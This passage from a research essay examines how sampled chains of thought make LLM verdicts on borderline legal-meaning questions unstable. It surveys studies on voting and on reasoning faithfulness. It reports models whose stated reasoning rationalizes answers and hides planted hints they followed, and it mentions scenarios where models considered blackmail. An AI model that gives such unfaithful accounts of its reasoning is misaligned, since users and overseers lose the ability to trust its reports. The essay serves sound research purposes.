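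This counts against the idea that a model trained to reason will reliably reduce a problem to what matters. It doesn't show that reasoning made those models worse, because models from different developers also differ in many other ways. Turning "disagree that John is not covered" into "John is covered" follows a fixed rule and is easy to check, but deciding which features of a constitutional argument are relevant takes judgment, and even a long chain of thought can get it wrong.

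Ordinary users are also more likely to vary the story than the grammar of the question. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took scenarios from LegalBench, a collection of legal test questions for language models, and rewrote each one in the voice of a calm layperson and then a distressed one. It kept the questions and scoring the same. Across three frontier models, the effect of phrasing depended on the area of law and on the model, and the smallest effects were close to zero. For this sort of rewording, the model has to work out which facts in a rambling or distressed account bear on the question, rather than cancel a "not". A rewrite may also have dropped or blurred a fact that the original stated outright, in which case a different verdict could be correct.

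## How one sampled line of reasoning fixes the verdict

A reasoning model can reduce nine wordings to the same question and still answer it differently from one run to the next, because it samples a new chain of thought each time. Its overall probability of answering yes is the average of its probabilities of yes after each possible chain, weighted by how likely the chain is. When nearly every chain makes either yes or no almost certain, almost all the variation between runs comes from which chain the model samples. In the invented canoe example, the choice of definition accounts for about 80% of the variance in the verdicts.

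### Two chains about a wheelchair

In Tobia's survey, 51% of people said that a wheelchair is a vehicle. The table shows two chains of thought about that question, one starting from what vehicles are for and the other from typical vehicles. Both the chains and the percentages are invented. Each percentage is the share of final answers that would be yes if the model finished the chain many times from that point.

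| Chain that starts from function | Chance of yes | Chain that starts from typical examples | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is about everyday speech. | 52% | The question is about everyday speech. | 52% |
| I'll start with what vehicles are for. | 88% | I'll start with what people usually call vehicles. | 16% |
| They carry people or goods from place to place. | 94% | Those are cars, trucks and buses, which have engines and use roads. | 7% |
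| A wheelchair carries a person from place to place. | 98% | Many wheelchairs have no engine, and they go where people walk. | 3% |
| So the answer is yes. | 100% | So the answer is no. | 0% |

Both chains are sensible, and a user who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it. Most of the shift in the model's verdict comes from the sentence that picks an approach, and almost none comes from the conclusion, even though it is the only sentence that states a verdict.

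In such a table, the chance of a yes at any point in a chain must equal the average of the chances after each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. If the model picks the two approaches equally often, 88% and 16% average to 52%, the chance before it picked. So the chance doesn't drift toward either verdict on average, but in each chain it has to end at 0 or 1. If *p* is the chance of a yes at the start, the squared changes along a chain must add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is one half, that is 0.25, which could be a single jump of 50 percentage points or 25 steps of 10 points each. Only experiments can show which pattern is more common.

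### Looking for the jump

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked these chances token by token in GPT-3.5. For each question, the model first generated one response by always taking the most likely token. At each position in that response, the researchers tried up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to check for sudden changes in how often each answer came up. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

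| Task | Questions with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice math problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Saying whether a coin is still heads up after some flips | 0% |

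One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last, so confidence at the end of a chain is a poor predictor of whether another run would give the same answer.

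Some of the tokens that changed the answer looked trivial. In a word problem about electricity, the likeliest answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis. (The correct answer was 21, which the chain had already made unlikely.)

Even a long chain of reasoning can leave the verdict unsettled until the model states its answer. In three of the tasks, many of the sudden changes came near the end. On a physics question about acceleration, the model had a 54% chance of starting its answer with 9 and a 29% chance of starting it with 8, and that digit determined which option it chose.

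The coin task was the only one with yes-or-no answers, and none of its chains had a sudden change. But a chain can have no sudden change even when other likely tokens would have led to a different answer. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing an answer without sampling a token that shifts the outcome probabilities by a wide margin (more than about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). This chance averaged only 20% on the coin task, and the averages for all seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. They concluded that models are often a single token away from a very different answer.

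GPT-3.5 is an old model that wasn't trained to reason, and none of the tasks is about what a word applies to. The percentages in the table are also rough, because each task has only 30 questions.

### The sentences that set a course

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did something similar with sentences, using a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten hard math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

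To measure how much a sentence affected the final answer, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning, then compared the final answers from the two sets. Without this filter, an important sentence could look unimportant because the model nearly always wrote it again.

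Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. With an older method, in which researchers interrupt the chain and force an immediate answer, calculations seem to matter most, because the model can't give the right number before working it out. But often an earlier sentence had already determined that the model would do that calculation.

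One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer fell over several sentences, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. The chance then rose sharply, before the model had done any of the conversion. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this rise.

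Choosing to start from what vehicles are for is a plan in the same sense, so these results fit the constructed wheelchair chains. But in math, checking tends to bring chains with different plans back to the same answer. After reaching 19, for example, the model identified the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and found that it had counted a leading zero. A model that has argued from function might also point out that people rarely call a wheelchair a vehicle, but no calculation would show which consideration should decide the verdict.

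### Drifting toward an answer

Some of the same researchers later argued in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) that a single chain reveals little about how a model reaches its decisions, and that researchers should study the whole distribution of chains. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, read a résumé and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. The researchers used eight prompts on which the model's answers varied from run to run, with an average yes rate of 46%.

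For each version of a résumé, they sampled 500 chains, restarted each chain once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the yes rate after the model wrote a sentence from that group. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that lowered the yes rate most. Mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered the chance of an interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a no 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect of its own because the text before it had already made a no nearly certain.

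A remark about bilingualism can change the course of a model's reasoning about an IT worker, even though bilingualism isn't a defect in one. Whether a model mentions that a wheelchair has no engine could likewise depend on chance and affect the verdict.

Some chains lead to an answer gradually rather than through one decisive sentence. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint that a professor favored one option. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint, had the model complete the chain 100 times, and repeated this with progressively longer openings. The share of runs that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer.

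Some rise was inevitable because the selected chains all ended in the hinted answer, but it was gradual, with many sentences each contributing a little. A verdict on whether a term covers a case can therefore depend on the sampled chain even if no sentence in it looks like a turning point. Whether a chain that omits the hint gives the model's real reasons is a separate question.

Inserting a sentence into a chain of thought, or deleting one, can give a misleading picture of how much that sentence matters. In scenarios where a model considered blackmail or whistleblowing, sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from other chains barely changed the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. Deletion can mislead because models often wrote the same idea again later. An experiment on the wheelchair question should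 therefore compare openings that the model writes itself, and check whether the model returns to an argument from function after that argument is deleted.

### The same lawsuit, twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested how often a model's reasoning leads to different verdicts on the same hard legal question. The researchers took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed. They then asked each tested model to think step by step about which party should win, giving it exactly the same text 20 times at temperature zero.

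| Model | Questions on which both parties won at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked different winners. The expert found that the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently in the two answers, and that none of the analyses was unsound.

One question concerned a state law that withheld certain criminal records from anyone who wanted to use them to advertise to the people charged. Under the relevant free-speech test, such a restriction must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. When a model ruled for the state, it found that the restriction met this standard, and when it ruled against the state, it found that the restriction didn't. Whether the restriction meets the standard is close to a term-coverage question,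 and all three models split almost evenly on it, with their most common verdicts making up 60%, 55% and 50% of the 20 runs.

Commercial services don't always give the same answer at temperature zero, though they are expected to. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest reasons, such as servers adding the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. A chain of thought could magnify these differences. When a model answers directly, a rounding error matters only if yes and no are almost tied. A chain has hundreds of tokens, and a rounding error that decides a near tie at any of them could change the rest of the text.

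The study had no condition in which the models answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning made them less stable. Its measure is also strict, because it counts a question with one dissenting run the same as one that splits evenly. If a model picks the less common winner in 5% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs will differ from the rest. On many questions, GPT-4o and Gemini each picked the same winner in almost every run.

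The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected if instability in one model were unrelated to instability in the others. Whether different chains of reasoning lead to different verdicts therefore seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the case. Stable judgments also showed little accuracy, as Claude agreed with the courts 53% of the time and GPT-4o 54%.

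Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1, a reasoning model, on 50 of the questions. Although OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1, o1 was unstable on 14 of them (28%, give or take 12 points), a somewhat lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature zero. Longer reasoning may be the cause, but they had no way to test this.

### How a prompt changes the mix of chains

The wording of a prompt can change the verdict by making some chains of reasoning more likely than others, even when the verdict that follows from each chain stays the same. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) shows this kind of shift in GPT-5, though its subject is how to interpret a citation.

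The citation is in a 1975 footnote, which states that Derek Price introduced a distinction and that Gilbert and Woolgar then "reiterated" it. This may be a neutral record, but Gilbert later suggested that it could also be a veiled rebuke to him and Woolgar for not crediting Price. Simons first had GPT-5 classify the citation 30 times under a published scheme. It chose a "supplementary" category every time, but for Gilbert and Woolgar's work it chose the subcategory "perfunctory" in 19 runs and "additional information" in 11.

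So whether a difference between runs matters depends on where the term's boundary lies. The same 30 answers would make GPT-5 look perfectly stable on whether the citation is "supplementary" but unstable on whether it is "perfunctory".

Simons then gave GPT-5 the full texts and asked 90 times for five different readings of the footnote. Half the prompts asked for the readings directly. The other half first had the model work through three steps, including checking its expectations against the cited works and looking for loaded words. Some prompts also included a paragraph of examples of what citations can do. He sorted the 450 readings into 21 recurring themes and compared how often each appeared.

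| Change to the prompt | Readings that became more common | Readings that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the three steps | The footnote presents the distinction as settled (+6 points); it borrows Gilbert and Woolgar's authority (+6) | It justifies using the distinction loosely (−9); it signals a pragmatic attitude (−7) |
| Examples that suited the footnote | It plays down Gilbert and Woolgar's discussion (+9); it appeals to rival camps (+6); it stresses that Price was first (+5) | It challenges the general discussion of the distinction (−3) |
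| Examples that suited it poorly | It caters to the journal's reviewers (+9); it guides newcomers to the literature (+5) | It justifies using the distinction loosely (−9); it turns the distinction into something to test (−5) |

The clearest effect was on the reading about newcomers, which appeared eight times, always after a prompt that mentioned references for students. About three of the 63 comparisons could look significant by chance, but Simons highlights 12. The prompts mostly changed how often GPT-5 gave each reading, while the overall range stayed much the same. None of the 450 readings reproduced Gilbert's suggestion of a rebuke. Requiring five different readings probably made unusual ones more common than in ordinary use.

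Shifts of this size matter for a yes-or-no question only if the affected readings lead to different verdicts and the model is close to evenly split. Suppose that rewording the wheelchair question moves 9 percentage points of probability from the opening about function to the opening about typical examples. The chance of a yes falls by 0.09 × (0.88 − 0.16), or about 6.5 points, from 52% to 45.5%. A user who asks once would hardly notice, but the majority verdict over many sampled chains would change from yes to no.

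### Taking a vote

Majority voting is the standard remedy for depending on a single chain. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models answer each question 40 times and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This approximates the weighted average over chains, since likelier chains are sampled more often and so contribute more votes. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions like the one about the pear.

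Voting across sampled chains works when correct chains agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. In a math problem, mistakes can lead to many different wrong numbers, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. When the only possible answers are yes and no, every mistaken chain gives the same wrong answer, so voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time. A borderline case may have no right answer, and then the vote only shows which answer the model tends to give under that prompt.

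Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probabilities. Accuracy on GSM8K was practically the same, at 74.1%, because the probabilities were all similar. They were therefore little help in telling good chains from bad ones.

If each chain has a chance *p* of ending in yes, the chance that yes wins a vote among *n* chains, with *n* odd, is

P(yes wins) = Σ (*n* choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

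Suppose one wording gives "yes" a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. The table shows what happens as the number of votes grows.

| Votes per verdict | Yes wins under the 60% wording | Two verdicts under the same wording agree | Verdicts under the two wordings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% | 43% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% | 4% |

Voting makes repeated verdicts under the same wording more consistent but widens the gap between verdicts under the two wordings, so within-prompt variation becomes between-prompt variation. With 101 votes, each wording produces a consistent verdict, and the two verdicts nearly always contradict each other.

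When both wordings favor the same answer, voting makes their verdicts agree more often. If yes has a 70% chance under one wording and 55% under the other, single verdicts agree 52% of the time and verdicts based on 25 votes agree 69% of the time. Voting makes the verdicts agree less often when the wordings favor opposite answers, which is most likely in borderline cases.

### Voting across wordings

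One answer is to spread the votes over several wordings. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, use a more elaborate version of this idea for math and logic problems. They have the model write a chain for the original question, then put the same chain after paraphrases of the question and look for tokens that the model would no longer have written. In one problem, the model had written "subtracting", but "winning" was more likely after a paraphrase, and substituting it led to the correct answer. So rewording a question can change what the model writes next even when its reasoning so far is the same.

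Shi and colleagues pick the most sensitive token in the chain, try several alternatives, and finish each resulting chain under the original question and the paraphrases. They then choose the answer that recurs most often across the wordings. They report that this improves accuracy. The method is based on their observation that chains leading to correct answers are more stable when the question changes.

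Testing whether the verdict stays the same across wordings may not help with a wheelchair. A chain of reasoning that starts from function could lead to yes under every wording, while one that starts from typical examples could always lead to no. Both would pass the test, so it would give no reason to prefer either.

Simply pooling the votes hides the effect of wording. If 25 chains are sampled for each of the three wordings of the canoe question, with yes rates of 70%, 55% and 40%, yes wins the combined vote about 82% of the time, although one wording leans clearly toward no. The result also depends on which wordings are on the list. Replacing the 70% wording with another at 40% reduces yes's chance of winning to about 19%. A litigant could therefore choose a list of prompts that favors their side, just as they could choose a single prompt. Publishing the count for each wording, such as 18,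 14 and 10 yeses out of 25, would show a disagreement that is hidden in the combined result of 42 to 33.

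## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

If a model's verdict on whether a word applies to a wheelchair changes with the argument it starts from, the argument has at least affected the verdict. A stable verdict is harder to interpret, because the model may be following the same good argument every time, or it might answer yes regardless of what it wrote.

### Three roles for a chain of thought

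Suppose a chain of thought concludes that a canoe is a vehicle because it carries people. It could be related to the verdict in any of these ways:

- The chain determines the verdict. If the model had written that vehicles have engines, it would have answered no.
- The chain accompanies the verdict. The model would have answered yes anyway, because it associates canoes strongly enough with vehicles. The reasons may still be good ones.
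- The chain rationalizes the verdict. Something that the chain doesn't mention settled the matter, such as the user's remark that a lawyer friend thinks canoes count. If the friend had thought the opposite, the model would have argued for no just as fluently.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for chains that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer.

A model's verdicts can be stable even when its stated reasons are rationalizations. Suppose the lawyer friend's opinion is in the prompt and the model answers yes in 97 of 100 runs, with arguments based on function in some runs, boating law in others and a dictionary in still others. If every prompt variant includes the remark, the flip rate will also be close to zero. The model would have produced an argument for yes in any case, so the variety of arguments adds no support for the answer, even though it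 looks like independent corroboration. Only deleting the remark would reveal its effect.

Path dependence is reassuring in one respect, because a verdict that changes with the sampled chain of thought was not fixed before the reasoning began.

### Planting a cue

The usual test for rationalization adds a cue to the prompt and compares the model's answers with and without it. When the answer changes to match the cue, researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Their cues included sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. The models changed their answers to match. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes them as using the chain of thought to rationalize answers that came from superficial cues.

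Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hints in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The table covers the five text hints and omits the sixth, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

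| Hint | Answers it changed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

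Overall, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most likely to occur in ordinary use, since people mention what an expert thinks and return to questions the model has already answered.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment and should not be treated as fixed properties of the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the chains and 94.8% with a method that began by matching keywords. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a looser criterion and possible updates to the model explain the difference from that earlier figure.

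Random variation also affects the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of this kind should allow for answers and explanations that vary between runs, but Young ran each prompt only once. Some answers will have moved to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the chain to acknowledge. When the wrong answer was moved to the top of the list, 186 answers changed, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If 186 of the 650 changes after the "earlier conversation" hint were also due to chance, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

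In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and never in its answers. Someone who asks such a model about "landscaping" and reads only the final answer could easily miss that the model was following a remark in the prompt.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But planted cues may soon reveal little about whether the strongest models' stated reasoning is faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the test depends on the model falling for the cue, which happens less often as models improve. If a model ignores the cue, there is no influence for its chain of thought to mention or omit.

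### Answering a question and its reverse

Researchers can detect rationalization without planting a cue, by checking whether a model argues for contradictory answers. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so that the correct answer to exactly one question in each pair should be yes. Fifteen models then reasoned through each question ten times.

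One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

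One such pair could occur by chance, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favor either yes or no across all questions of that type, and its errors had to be in the favored direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
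| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking briefly | 0.04% |

The three models with the lowest rates here are all reasoning models, and 0.04% is only 2 of 4,834 pairs. The criteria are strict, so the test could miss weaker cases. When the researchers sampled more answers from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

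A model may contradict itself without having settled on an answer before reasoning. Reversing the question might lead it to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. The chain would then be the cause, and the contradiction would be an example of path dependence. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation, but they offer two reasons to suspect rationalization. For the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs cited the same facts both times and differed only in the argument, as with "south of". They also found that the model's internal activations partly encoded the lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began.

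More thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, the short-budget version declined to answer for lack of information, while the long-budget version invented reasons for a yes or a no. A model might likewise invent reasons for a definite verdict on whether a word applies in a borderline case, instead of answering "it depends", though this study didn't test that.

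The questions in this study had correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues leave matters of judgment to future work, since several arguments may be valid there. For word meaning, one could ask a model whether a canoe is a better example of a vehicle than a skateboard is, then ask again with the canoe and skateboard swapped. Answering yes to both questions is a contradiction, even though people can reasonably disagree about which is the better example. Answering no to both could mean a tie.

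### Choosing first and counting later

The contents of a chain can also suggest that the answer came before the reasoning. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models numerical comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the numbers. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures. The strongest misleading influence was the order in which the question named the two items. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favored.

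When the Qwen3 models reasoned first, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their choices matched their own numbers more often, by a similar margin. But a model that looked up both numbers and compared them should have made a matching choice nearly every time, and these models didn't. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the chains and found many in which the model appeared to choose first and then produce numbers that supported its choice. They give no count, and a model that names an answer early in a chain may still revise it. In other chains, the model skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens.

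So a chain can improve accuracy overall even if its stated reasons are rationalizations in particular cases. One can check the numbers in these chains against the figure the model gives when asked only for the river's length. A chain about a canoe rarely contains anything so easy to verify.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds many cases in which Qwen3-8B's stated reasons don't fully explain its verdict, even without planted cues. Some chains leave out something important to the decision without giving a false reason, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do. Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, so the result may not carry over to today's leading models.

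### Changing the chain and watching the verdict

One way to measure how much the chain itself contributes is to stop the model after each step, make it answer, and see how its confidence changes. Planted cues and reversed questions don't measure this. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, mostly of kinds where reasoning improves accuracy only a little.

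Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases after writing a chain of thought, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%. "Distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the chains of a stronger one, changed theirs in 65%. When the answer didn't change, the model's confidence in it often stayed flat from the first step to the last, as one would expect if the chain only accompanied or rationalized the answer.

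The researchers then planted cues and found that whether a chain influences the verdict is separate from whether it reports what influenced the verdict. In some distilled models, confidence in the cued answer rose as the chain progressed, so the chain helped to produce the answer, but it never mentioned the cue. In the reasoning models, confidence in the cued answer was high from the start and stayed there, so the chain had little effect, even when it correctly explained the answer by acknowledging the cue.

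An unchanged answer is also harmless in easy cases. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain when they already leaned strongly toward it. Unfaithful chains were more likely when the initial leaning was weak. If this holds for words, a chain about whether a truck is a vehicle probably doesn't change the verdict or hide the real reason for it. Judgments about a canoe are more worrying, because a stray remark in the prompt can more easily sway a model that has no strong view.

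Another approach is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model may not have needed that step.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, objects that many such tests mainly measure where the chain states its answer, rather than where the important reasoning happens. The chains in common math tests end with a line such as "The answer is 24." When he corrupted the last third of these chains, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. But when he removed the answer line and corrupted the last third of what remained, accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

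He also varied the steps and the answer line independently. The table shows how often the same model gave the correct answer, with 300 problems in each cell.

| Steps in the chain | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

The line stating the answer affected the model's verdict far more than the steps before it. If an experimenter corrupts the middle of such a chain but leaves the last line intact, the verdict will stay the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model only rationalizes.

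The problem seems to shrink as models get larger. When the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line every time, a 14-billion-parameter Phi model 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 1% of the time. Garcia's preprint has a single author and deals mostly with arithmetic, and its models were reading chains they hadn't written. When they wrote their own, they had settled on the answer early in under 5% of cases. So his results are a reason for caution about the tests, but they don't show that chains have no effect on the answer.

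An experiment to test whether the stated reasons produce the verdict on a canoe should first delete any sentence that already gives the verdict, such as "so a canoe counts". It should then alter the criterion in the chain's definition, because "a canoe has no engine" supports the verdict "no" only if that definition requires an engine.

### Hiding the case from the definition

Because Engel and McAdams's definition-first prompt named the object, GPT-3.5 Turbo could have fitted its definition to that object. A model that is already likely to call a canoe a vehicle can define a vehicle as a "means of transport", without mentioning roads or engines, and the verdict will then appear to follow from the definition.

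To check for this, an experimenter could do the following:

1. Ask the model many times to define "vehicle", telling it only that it will have to classify some object. These are the hidden-case definitions.
2. Ask again in the same words, but name the canoe. These are the shown-case definitions.
3. Have people, or a different model, judge whether each definition covers a canoe. The judges should see a made-up word in place of "vehicle", as in Tobia's experiments.
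4. Swap definitions between runs, giving a run that produced a broad definition a narrow one from another run and vice versa, and see whether the verdict changes.

The comparison in step 3 shows whether the case affected the definition, and the swap shows whether the definition affects the verdict. A model can pass either test and fail the other, as in these invented results for the canoe.

| Invented model | Hidden-case definitions that cover a canoe | Shown-case definitions that cover a canoe | Yes after a broad definition | Yes after a narrow definition |
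|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its definition | 60% | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Ignores its definition | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Fits the definition to a settled verdict | 60% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Fits the definition, then follows it | 60% | 90% | 95% | 5% |

The model in the last row shows why both parts are necessary. Its verdict changes when its definition is swapped, which alone would suggest that it reasons from the definition. However, seeing the canoe first made the model write broad definitions more often, which raised its overall rate of yes from 59% to 86%. The definition produces the verdict, but it also reflects a leaning the model had before it wrote anything.

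The two sets of definitions may differ for a good reason. Thinking about a canoe may remind the model that not all vehicles use roads, and a careful lexicographer would also revise a definition after noticing a case that it handles badly. The other objects on Tobia's list can help to distinguish a sensible correction from a change that only makes the definition fit the canoe. A sensible correction should also make the definition work better for objects that the prompt didn't name, such as a life raft, while the other kind of change will make it work no better, or worse, for them.

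Sentences from outside a chain had little effect in the experiments by Macar and colleagues, so a weak result from the swap may only mean that the model ignored the inserted text. Taking the replacements from other runs of the same prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a definition ends by saying that it covers canoes, the experimenter also has to cut that part, or the swap will have Garcia's problem.

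Neither Engel and McAdams nor any of the faithfulness studies above ran this check. It would require only 2,600 definitions, with 100 hidden-case definitions shared across all 25 of Tobia's objects and 100 shown-case definitions for each object. If about half the definitions covered a given object, the margin of error on the difference for that object would be about ±14 percentage points, but a consistent tendency across the 25 objects would be much easier to detect.

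### Reasons that are useful anyway

One could reply that the origin of a reason hardly matters. If a model's stated reason is that a canoe carries people but a baby carrier does too, a reader can judge that reason on its merits, even if the model would have output "yes" without it. Human judges also sometimes start with a hunch, as Newsom did with his photographs of the trampoline, and we still want them to publish reasons that others can challenge.

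Waldon and colleagues defend a similar use of chatbots, in which judges do the interpreting but argue with a model that might raise a consideration they had overlooked. Variation between runs is then useful, because each run may raise something new. Rationalization does little harm, since judges can ask for the best case for each side and ignore the model's verdict.

This reply works only for reasons the reader can check. In one of their demonstrations, a small model called Ministral supported its position on "physically restrained" with a dictionary definition that didn't exist. It also doesn't help someone who, like Newsom, wants the verdict itself as evidence of how people use a word. If a stray remark in the prompt determined the verdict, a good argument for that verdict doesn't make it better evidence.

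Another use of stated reasons is to predict what the model will do next, and here there is evidence that they help. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

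gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, would give a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides. Using chains of thought in place of the explanations led to the same conclusions.

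However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

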